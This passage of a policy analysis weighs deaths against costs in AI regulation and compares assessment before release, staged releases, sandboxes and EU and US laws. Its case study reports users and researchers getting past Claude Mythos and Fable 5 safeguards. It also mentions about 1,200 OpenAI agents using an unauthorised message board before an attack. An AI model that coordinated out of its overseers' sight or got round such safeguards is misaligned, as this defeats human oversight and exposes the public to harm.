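Legal uncertainty may also stop people from inventing. Gans cites a study that found patents for medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the missing inventions may never appear. But this is evidence about the fear of lawsuits, so it counts against remedies after deployment as well as assessment beforehand.

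Sunstein recommends comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. In the two-period example, when an assessment can reveal continuing harm, waiting is $4 million better than releasing the system, even after counting the $10 million of benefits that users lose in the first period. Release would be the better choice if waiting also caused permanent losses of more than $4 million. For example, the developer might run out of money while waiting, or customers might commit to a more dangerous rival.

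A temporary delay usually closes off fewer choices than a permanent harm. A regulator that holds back a model in June can allow it in July, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. A lasting ban is harder to defend on these grounds, because it may prevent people from learning that the technology is safe. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments routinely update rules for new technologies as they learn more.

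Making a rule easy to change also has a drawback. Sunstein notes that governments sometimes benefit from committing themselves in advance, because a firm rule can withstand pressure from interest groups and short-term thinking. If an AI law came up for renewal every two years, the companies it restrained could try to weaken it each time.

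## How should deaths be weighed against money?

A reasonable approach is to spend up to the amount regulators already use to prevent each expected death, about $14 million in the United States, and up to a few times that when the people at risk had no say. Spending much more can cause more deaths than it prevents, because delay and lost income can also kill people.

### What money can restore

A developer can refund a customer it overcharged, but damages for a death go to the victim's family and can't compensate the person who died. Liability can protect potential victims only by giving developers a reason to be careful, and it does that only if they expect to pay enough. This weakens the case for acting after deployment, unless monitoring can find the fault before anyone dies.

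### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the monetary value regulators assign to preventing one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* describes two ways to find out what people would pay. Researchers can ask them in surveys, or study choices such as buying a helmet or taking a riskier job for higher wages.

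The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates every year. British figures are much lower. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the cost to society of a death at work at £2,264,000, or about $3 million, in its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output.

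Deaths enter the break-even inequality through H, the size of the harm:

H = financial losses + number of deaths × value of a statistical life.

In the earlier worked example, an assessment lowered the probability of harm by one percentage point. If the only harm were deaths, the assessment would break even at the following death tolls.

| Upfront cost | Break-even harm | Deaths at the US value | Deaths at the British value |
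|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3 billion | About 210 | About 1,000 |
| $114 million | $11.4 billion | About 800 | About 3,800 |

An accident that would kill 500 people therefore justifies the $30 million assessment at the American value but not at the British one. The OECD notes that official figures in the United States and Canada are higher than European ones even after adjusting for income. Agencies in the same country can also use different values. New Zealand's transport agency raised its value from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in 2023, far above the figure other public agencies there were using.

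The name misleads many people. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, stresses that the figure is the value of a small change in risk and "not the value of a life". It adds that leaving the figure out would in effect value human safety at zero. But the method becomes unreliable when the risk is large. At $14.2 million per death, avoiding a 10% risk of dying would be worth $1.42 million to each person, which is more than most people own. The figure is therefore of little use for valuing the prevention of a catastrophe that threatened a large part of the population.

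### Damages for death and a developer's incentives

Courts usually start from the income the victim would have provided to dependants, and many add a limited sum for grief. In England and Wales, the government set the fixed payment for bereavement at £15,120 in 2020. The family of a retired person who supported nobody may therefore have only a small claim. American juries sometimes award tens of millions of dollars, so there is no typical figure. As a rough guide, the US government's fund for families of those killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks paid an average of about $2 million per death. That is roughly $3.5 million in 2025 prices, or a quarter of the value of a statistical life.

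In Britain, a death at work costs the employer £111,200 on average, about 5% of the cost to society, according to the Health and Safety Executive. The organisation best placed to prevent the death therefore bears little of the loss. The £111,200 is not a measure of court damages.

Damages below the value society places on preventing a death can make a developer careless, even if it can afford any damages and every family sues. For example, at $14.2 million per death, a $10 million safeguard that would prevent two expected deaths is worth $28.4 million to society. If damages are $3.5 million per death, the safeguard saves the developer only $7 million, so the developer leaves it out. Courts could correct the incentive by making the developer pay $14.2 million per death, perhaps with part going to the state, but this would still not compensate the people who died.

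### Two accidents with the same expected cost

Consider two invented AI systems. One makes payments for a bank's customers, and the other recommends drug doses to hospital patients.

| | Payment agent | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure | 1% | 1% |
| Harm if it fails | A million customers lose $1,420 each | 100 patients die |
| Harm in dollars | $1.42 billion | $1.42 billion |
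| Expected cost | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| Damages if everyone sues | $1.42 billion | About $350 million |

Suppose an assessment costs $10 million and halves either risk. It prevents $7.1 million of expected harm in each case, so comparing expected costs favours deploying both systems without assessing them first. Yet many people would want the dosing assistant assessed. Counting each death at one and a half times its official value would be enough to justify the assessment.

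One reason to give deaths extra weight is that nobody can compensate the victims. Economists can reply that people can accept payment for a risk in advance, as workers do when they take a dangerous job for higher wages. If a million patients use the dosing assistant, each faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying from its failure. At the American value, that risk equals a loss of $14.20. A patient who expects to gain more than $14.20 from the assistant is better off using it, even though a failure could kill 100 patients.

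This reply depends on consent. A patient who knows the risk can refuse to use the assistant, but someone who dies in an AI-assisted terrorist attack may never have used AI at all. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations are deciding how much risk the public should bear, a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy the experts' job ended once they had measured the risk. This is a strong argument against letting a developer choose its own limit, but it doesn't show how strict the limit should be. Voters might accept more risk than the developer would, and people in other countries would have no vote.

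Fairness is another reason, because expected cost doesn't reflect how a loss is divided among people. Starr described a way of valuing harm in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On that view, 100 deaths are worse than a million losses of $1,420, because most of the customers could recover from their losses.

The official value of a life also leaves out some losses. Hopkins recounts an American proposal to require rear-view cameras in new cars, at a cost of about $2 billion a year. It failed a cost-benefit test that valued each life at around $9 million. But about 40% of the people killed in the accidents the cameras were meant to prevent were very young children, and the drivers were their parents. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviewed such rules, thought officials should give weight to the parents' lifelong anguish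 even though they couldn't price it.

Hopkins goes further and argues that some principles don't depend on comparing costs and benefits. Under the polluter-pays principle, a company that runs a dangerous facility has to pay for preventing accidents, whatever the financial benefit to the people it might harm. However, the OECD statement that Hopkins quotes refers to "reasonable measures", and it is hard to decide what is reasonable without considering cost. The principle is more useful for deciding who should pay for a safety case than whether to require one.

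Hopkins also suggests treating major accidents as crimes, since they usually result from negligence and people expect protection from crime as a right. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But governments limit what they spend on policing too, and an AI system might fail in a way a careful developer could not have foreseen.

### Lives in the European offshore analysis

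The European Commission's analysis of offshore safety cases, which assumed that safety cases would halve the cost of accidents, shows how deaths can have almost no effect on a calculation. The Commission noted that British authorities valued a life at $2.4 million and concluded that the cost of lost lives was not "significant" compared with the other costs. It defined a major accident by damage to the installation or the length of an oil blowout, regardless of how many people died.

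At $2.4 million each, the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha come to about $400 million. Hopkins puts the cost of the Deepwater Horizon disaster at $40 billion, a hundred times as much. The current American value per death would raise the Piper Alpha figure to $2.4 billion, still only 6% of the cost of Deepwater Horizon.

Leaving out a small benefit matters little if the others already justify the rule, but it matters more when officials compare precautions. Better lifeboats could save most of a crew without reducing an oil spill, while a device that stops spills might protect few workers. The lifeboats would have no value in an analysis that counted only property and clean-up costs. In other fields, reducing the risk of death can be the main benefit. It accounted for 70% of all the benefits in a review of 115 major American regulations, according to the OECD.

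### Should 100 deaths together count for more than 100 separate deaths?

Many people fear one large disaster more than many smaller accidents that kill the same number in total. Hopkins quotes Sunstein's argument that disasters do harm beyond the deaths they cause. After a plane crash, frightened travellers may switch to more dangerous forms of transport. A dam collapse at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia killed 120 people and left 4,000 homeless. Nearly two years later, psychiatric researchers found survivors who still lacked energy or direction, partly because their community had broken up.

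One rule of thumb squares the number of deaths to give extra weight to disasters that kill many people. At $10 million per life, it produces these values.

| Deaths in one accident | Ordinary value | Value under the square rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 100 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 trillion |

Under the rule, preventing 100 deaths in one accident is worth more than preventing another Deepwater Horizon. Hopkins uses the rule to dramatise Sunstein's point but doesn't recommend it for real decisions.

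There are good reasons for that caution. The rule gives 100 deaths in one disaster the same value as 10,000 deaths in separate accidents, so a government that followed it would let 9,999 people die in separate accidents to save 100 who would die together. The valuation also depends on what counts as one accident. If a fault in a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides over a year, the rule would value the harm at $10 trillion as a single event but $10 billion as 1,000 separate ones. It would value a million deaths in one disaster at $10 quintillion, tens of thousands of times what the world produces in a year, so even a tiny probability of such a disaster would outweigh every other consideration.

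It is better to estimate the wider effects of a disaster separately and add them to H. At $10 million per life, 100 deaths count as $1 billion of harm. If they would also cause $2 billion of harm through fear, disrupted travel and psychological illness, the total would be $3 billion, three times the value for the deaths alone. Others can check each part of this estimate.

### The British test of gross disproportion

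British law gives safety extra weight. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". According to the Health and Safety Executive, the courts have taken this to mean weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. An employer can refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, expresses this as a formula. A precaution is not worth taking if

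costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor.

HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. They start with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Applied to AI, the test would require an assessment unless

A + D + F > k × (p0 − p1)(H + L),

where k is the disproportion factor. The $10 million assessment of the dosing assistant costs about 1.4 times the harm it prevents. With a factor of 2, the developer would have to carry it out. The test covers health and safety, so it wouldn't apply to the payment agent. It therefore separates the two systems that plain expected cost treats alike.

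Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, holds all companies to the same standard, whether or not they can afford the precautions. If AI were regulated the same way, a small company would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI or leave the dangerous system unreleased.

Critics argue that the test leads to too much caution. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that in 2011 a judge in Britain's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended that precautions simply be proportionate to the risk. According to NEI Magazine, the taskforce complained that the current approach sometimes works as a "ratchet" that requires ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. For example, the target for the public's yearly radiation dose from a nuclear site is less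 than 1% of the average dose people in Britain receive from all sources.

In March 2026 the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, aiming to finalise the change by the end of the year. It accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations and committed to carrying them out by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time, according to White & Case's *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK* (2026).

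Frontier AI lacks the nuclear industry's decades of operating data, so there is less reason to think that AI regulators are already too cautious. But they could easily count the same caution twice. If a regulator used a probability of harm that was 10 times too high and then applied a factor of 10, it could demand precautions that cost 100 times what they were worth.

### Fixed limits on risk

A fixed limit protects people from a risk however expensive it is to reduce. British regulators combine limits with the disproportion test by sorting risks into three regions. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues call these regions unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Companies must reduce an unacceptable risk or stop the activity. They can continue an activity that poses a tolerable risk if further precautions would be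 grossly disproportionate, and they usually need to do little more about a broadly acceptable risk.

Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable for a member of the public, and one below about one in a million is broadly acceptable. The risk of an accident that would kill at least 50 people is also unacceptable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

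Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Starr proposed similar limits for nuclear power, with a maximum yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 per person and a design target of one in 100 million. If everyone in a country of 340 million people faced those risks, the maximum would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target would allow three or four. A limit on each person's risk can therefore permit many deaths if a technology reaches everyone, as AI might.

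The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths to one in ten million a year, which is much stricter than HSE's disaster limit in Britain. If HSE's limit were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be one in 100,000 a year for an event of that size. If it were tightened in proportion to the square of the number of deaths, it would be one in two million, still five times as high as the limit in the sketch.

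Expected cost alone can't justify a limit that strict if the event would kill about 1,000 people. A one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected cost of only $14,200 a year at the American value, so no developer would spend $5 million to reduce it. The limit makes more sense if the event could kill millions, or if the public is willing to pay far more to prevent disasters than ordinary deaths. Showing that any AI model meets the limit would also be extremely difficult.

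### Lives lost to delay

The strongest objection to giving deaths extra weight is that an assessment can lead to deaths as well as prevent them. Suppose the dosing assistant would prevent eight deaths a month by catching doctors' mistakes, and the assessment would delay it by a month. Halving a 1% chance of 100 deaths prevents half a death on average, so the assessment would lead to 7.5 more deaths than it prevented.

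Giving disasters extra weight can hide this loss. With a factor of 10, the half a life lost by releasing the assistant immediately counts as five, fewer than the eight lost by waiting, so immediate release is still better. Under the square rule it counts as 50, so a regulator would give up eight lives to save half a life. The argument from compensation does not help here, because nobody can compensate the patients who die waiting either.

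The UK government says the Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly can't take the wider benefits of nuclear power into account, and plans to let it consider climate change, national security and economic growth. An AI regulator with the same restriction would count the developer's spending but not the patients who died during the delay. Evidence from faster drug review in the United States suggests that such losses can be large.

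The objection is much weaker for systems that save few lives or have good substitutes, such as a new image generator. It can also fail for a system that saves many lives. If the dosing assistant's underlying model had a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 100 lives. An assessment that halved that risk would save an expected 50 lives, compared with the eight lost to delay, so it would be justified even if disasters were given no extra weight. The case is stronger still because most of the pandemic's victims would never have used the assistant or consented to its risks.

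### Deaths from economic losses

Financial accidents can kill people too. A computer outage can delay ambulances and operations, and someone who loses their savings may go without medicine or heating. If investigators can predict such deaths, they should count them in H as deaths.

Lost income may also shorten lives in ways that nobody can trace to a particular accident. Suppose every $100 million of lost income leads to one extra death. The payment agent's failure would then cause about 14 deaths, still far fewer than the dosing assistant's 100. Quick refunds could prevent many of those 14 deaths, which is another reason to consider harms that money can repair less serious.

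The same reasoning limits how much a government should spend on saving lives. If a precaution cost more than $100 million for each life it saved, and people paid for it out of their incomes, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. That limit is about seven times the American value of a statistical life, so a disproportion factor of 10 would exceed it. With the lower British value, a factor of 10 would allow spending of only about $30 million per life, which is within the limit.

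## Can a limited release replace assessment before deployment?

A limited release can replace a full safety case if harm grows with the number of users, appears quickly and stops when the developer withdraws the system. It is a poor substitute if a single user could cause a catastrophe, because even a small group might include such a user.

In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a limited group and sees what happens before deciding whether to release it more widely. Most people wait, as they would for a safety case, but a few get the benefits early and bear the risk.

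### How a test group produces information

Larger tests are more likely to reveal a problem. If a system harms one user in 10,000, a test with 1,000 users has a 10% chance of including a victim, while one with 30,000 users has a 95% chance.

Guerreiro and colleagues build this into a model of a developer that can sell an AI system in two periods. The harm to society is proportional to the number of users. Nobody knows how large it will be, but the developer expects less harm than the rest of society does. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or only to a test group. The chance that a test produces information is

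(m ÷ k)^a,

where m is the share of the population in the test, k is the share needed to be certain of learning something, and a is a number below 1. If k is 10% and a is 0.5, a test on 1% of the population has a chance of (0.01 ÷ 0.1)^0.5, or about 0.32. A tenth of the users therefore gives almost a third of the chance of learning something.

In an invented example, a system would bring $10 million of benefits per period if everyone used it, but has a 30% chance of being harmful. If a test reveals nothing, the system stays off the market because its expected harm is greater than its benefits. A successful test shows for certain whether the system is harmful. If it is harmless, everyone can use it in the second period, so a successful test is worth 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million.

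| Share of population in the test | Chance of learning | Expected value if a harmful system does $40 million of harm per period | Expected value if it does $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | $0.7 million | $0.6 million |
| 1% | 32% | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |
| 10% | 100% | $6.8 million | −$4 million |
| Everyone | 100% | $5 million | −$103 million |

The best test covers 10% of the population for the less harmful system but only about 1% for the more harmful one. If a system's expected benefits exceeded its expected harm from the start, the best choice in the model would be to release it to everyone, since that would also reveal any harm. If nobody could reverse the first release, a test would have no value, and the regulator could only permit the system or forbid it.

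### Why taxes fail when developers hide their beliefs

A developer that bears little of the harm will sell to too many people. A regulator could tax it an amount equal to the harm its system does. In the model, this would work if the developer and society agreed about the risk.

The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than society about the system's safety. Suppose society is right that the $400 million system has a 30% chance of being harmful, but the developer thinks the chance is 10%. The developer underestimates the tax it will pay, so it tests the system on 10% of the population instead of 1%. A developer that thought the chance was 2% would release the system to everyone, at an expected loss to society of $103 million.

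The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This corrects the cost of adding each user, but an optimistic developer still overvalues the test because it expects good news. In the example, the developer that believes the chance is 10% would test on about 1.7% of the population. To correct this too, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic, and the regulator can't see what they believe. A single tax rate suited to the average developer would make some tests too large and others too small.

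Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users during testing. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or require a test with a maximum number of users. After seeing the results, it approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will sell to as many people as the limit allows. The limit also works when a developer couldn't pay for all the harm its system might cause.

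This depends on the regulator's estimate being right. If the regulator thought the chance of harm was 30% when it was really 2%, it would allow a test on only 1% of the population. There would be a 68% chance that the test revealed nothing and the regulator blocked a system it should have released to everyone.

### Harms that a small test can miss or cause

The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users fits a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but not a system that could help a terrorist. Suppose 100 of a system's 100 million potential users would try to carry out a devastating attack, and any one of them could succeed. A random test group of one million people would have a 63% chance of including at least one of the 100. Limiting the release to 1% of users would therefore reduce the chance of an attack by only about a third. The reduction could be even smaller, because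 attackers might make a special effort to join the test.

A developer can keep attackers out of a limited release by vetting testers, but then learns little about what attackers would do. Red teams can imitate attackers, although red-teaming is a form of assessment before release.

Kaivanto argues that limiting a test's size and length can keep a risky system in the range where a regulator should wait and monitor. In the earlier example with weak tests, the regulator should prohibit a system that could do $1 trillion of harm. If a limited release reduced the possible harm to $10 billion, the regulator could allow the test and monitor it. But if a single tester could still do the full $1 trillion of harm, the regulator should refuse even the limited test.

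Some systems also behave differently at scale. About 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and a test with a few agents might not have revealed that they would work together. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a system that would do $400 million of harm at full scale would do $4 million in a test on 1% of the population. If harm grows with the square of the number of users, the same test would do only $40,000 of harm, which is much harder to notice.

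Harm can appear too late for a test to detect it. Guerreiro and colleagues allow early harm to differ from long-term harm, but assume that the difference averages zero. That assumption would be too optimistic for a tutoring system that weakened children's learning over several years, because a three-month test would almost always make it look safer than it was.

Finally, a test can do permanent harm if a tester copies dangerous information, even if the developer never releases the system more widely.

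### Limits that adapt to what the regulator learns

A long period without a disaster can make a developer too willing to expand. Suppose a developer and a regulator both think a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous system has a 5% chance each month of causing a $3 billion disaster. After a year without a disaster, both should lower their estimate that the system is dangerous to about 12%. The expected harm from another month of use would still be about $18 million. If that month would bring $10 million of benefits, the regulator should stop the system's use. But a developer that received all the benefits and expected to pay for only a quarter of the harm would continue.

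Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, use "weak optimism" for cases where the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same belief would stop. In their model, the developer learns privately as it develops or deploys a technology, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. They look for the policy that works best in the worst case.

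The answer is a fixed fee and a hard limit, with no extra charge for expanding up to the limit. This resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. Below the limit, the developer is free to respond to bad news. The developer is always more eager to continue than the regulator, so whenever the developer wants to stop, the regulator does too. The developer must stop at the limit, however confident it is. Without a hard limit, for example under a tax that rises steadily with development, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

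A hard limit also stops a developer with excellent reasons to think its system is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore recommend changing the limit as the regulator learns more, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. In the example, the regulator could allow wider use once its own evidence indicated less than about a 7% chance that the system was dangerous. It would need experts to judge that evidence, because accepting the developer's assurances would defeat the purpose of the limit.

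### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic set its own limits on the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It announced on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and did not plan to make the model generally available.

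Guerreiro and colleagues cite the project as a real example of the limited release in their theory, which is meant to reveal risks. But Anthropic's stated aim was to help defenders fix their software before attackers had similar models. It chose the organisations because their software was important, so they were not a random sample of future users.

A small group of unauthorised users got past the restrictions on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location partly from leaked information. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but a criminal group might have.

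Anthropic and its partners learned that the model could find flaws much faster than people could fix them. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 reports of serious flaws in open-source software and confirmed that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

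A limited release gives defenders a head start only if they can use the information in time, and fixing flaws has remained slow. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all kinds in open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%.

Outsiders have questioned the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details that would let others check its data. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, but the gap shows why a regulator shouldn't rely only on a developer's account of a test.

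### The general release that followed

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would get access once they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that many rivals would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model in the same class with new safeguards, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months after Anthropic considered existing safeguards inadequate. Anthropic is unlikely to have learned much from the 150 new organisations in a week.

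The evidence for releasing Fable 5 came largely from separate tests of its safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Glasswing's partners used the model for the kind of security work Fable 5's safeguards would block, so their experience couldn't show whether those safeguards would stop attackers.

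On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The models returned in stages. More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

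Anthropic could suspend the models quickly because it had kept their weights private, but users lost access for 19 days over a fault that may have posed little danger. Releasing the models to a test group first would have limited that loss as well. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so the episode led to more assessment before release.

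Anthropic has since kept two versions of its most capable model. Only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.2, while the public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Offering two versions is a third option besides the approval and withdrawal in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. It suits abilities that are valuable to a security team but dangerous in the public's hands, as long as the vetting works.

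### Evidence from regulatory sandboxes

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The sandbox let companies test new financial products under supervision and temporarily excused them from some rules. More than 50 regulators have since set up sandboxes, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to create them for AI.

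There is little evidence on whether sandboxes prevent harm, and their popularity doesn't show that they do. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a common objection that countries use sandboxes only to signal that they welcome innovation. It argues in response that sandboxes give regulators useful information, but this doesn't show how often the information changes a decision.

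Even strong results from finance might not apply to frontier AI. A company can refund a customer who loses money in a test, but it can't undo a cyberattack on a hospital. Also, companies choose to enter a financial sandbox because it relaxes the rules for them. The test that Guerreiro and colleagues propose would be compulsory for risky systems, so it would include developers who would rather avoid scrutiny.

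### When a small assessment and a staged release cost least

Suppose a system brings $20 million of benefits a month and has a 10% chance of being harmful. A harmful system would do $1 billion of damage in its first month if everyone used it, and the developer would then withdraw it. The developer could release it to everyone immediately, complete a full safety case first, or do a small assessment and then a one-month test.

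The full safety case costs $30 million, including delay, and halves the risk. The small assessment costs $1 million and checks only for abilities that would let one user do enormous damage. The limited release covers 10% of users, which is enough to show for certain whether the system is harmful, provided the damage is proportional to use. The other 90% lose $18 million of benefits while they wait.

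The table also gives figures, again invented, for a different danger, an attack that any one of many users could carry out and that the small assessment misses.

| Approach | Expected cost if harm is proportional to use | Expected cost if one user could do all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | $100 million | $100 million |
| Full safety case, then release to everyone | $80 million | $80 million |
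| Small assessment, then staged release | $29 million | $119 million |

When harm is proportional to use, the staged release costs least by a wide margin. The expected harm from the test is $10 million, so a full safety case that halved it would save only $5 million.

A staged release works worst when one user could do all the damage. The attack happens during the test if the test group includes an attacker, or after the general release if the developer keeps attackers out, so the test delays the benefits without reducing the harm.

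A staged release is better than releasing to everyone only if the expected harm it avoids exceeds the cost of waiting. In the first case, it avoids $90 million of expected harm and costs $19 million. If a harmful system would do only $100 million of damage in its first month, the staged release would avoid $9 million of expected harm at the same cost, so the developer should release the system to everyone and monitor it.

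The small assessment therefore has to be good at finding the most dangerous abilities, even if it ignores ordinary faults. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion. The full safety case would be cheaper than the staged release if there were more than about a 9% chance that the small assessment had missed such an ability.

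## Which AI systems do laws and bills require to be assessed first?

The European Union mainly sorts AI systems by their use, whereas California and New York look at a model's training computation and its developer's revenue. These laws make developers assess or describe their systems before release, but they rarely let a regulator refuse permission. The main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would go further, and they differ most over whether a developer must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous.

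### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can borrow money. AI that is a safety component in certain products is also high-risk if the law already requires an outside body to check the product.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must manage the risks, document how the system works and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. The provider doesn't have to argue that the system is safe overall, as it would in a safety case. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents, and national authorities can order the system off the market.

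A provider can also avoid most of these duties by documenting why its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. The company that would pay for the assessment is therefore the first to decide whether one is needed.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay could save companies the extra cost of complying before technical standards are ready. Until the duties apply, people harmed by these systems have to rely on older laws.

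The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and must reduce any risks found and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission but doesn't need its approval. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

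### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't set how safe a model has to be. If a developer promised a $5 million assessment in its framework and then skipped it, a single penalty would cost less than the assessment. The developer could also avoid the penalty by promising less in its framework.

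New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and made the law similar to California's.

| Law | What sorts the systems | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider | Monitoring, incident reports, withdrawal, fines |
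| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | Testing and risk reduction, but no approval | Incident reports, withdrawal, fines |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Published report and framework | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; penalties |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Published report and framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; penalties |

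### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The amended RAISE Act and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, use the same figures.

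Dividing one figure by the other gives

$1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million per person.

This is higher than the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life, but it isn't a valuation of life, because the clause counts a serious injury the same as a death and treats 51 deaths the same as a million. The clause also doesn't add people and property together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds, while killing 51 people would exceed the first even without property damage.

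The figures determine which risks a developer has to examine, not how much it should spend on preventing them. New York's original bill set its threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. The amendments doubled that implied amount, which shouldn't be read as a change in the value of a life.

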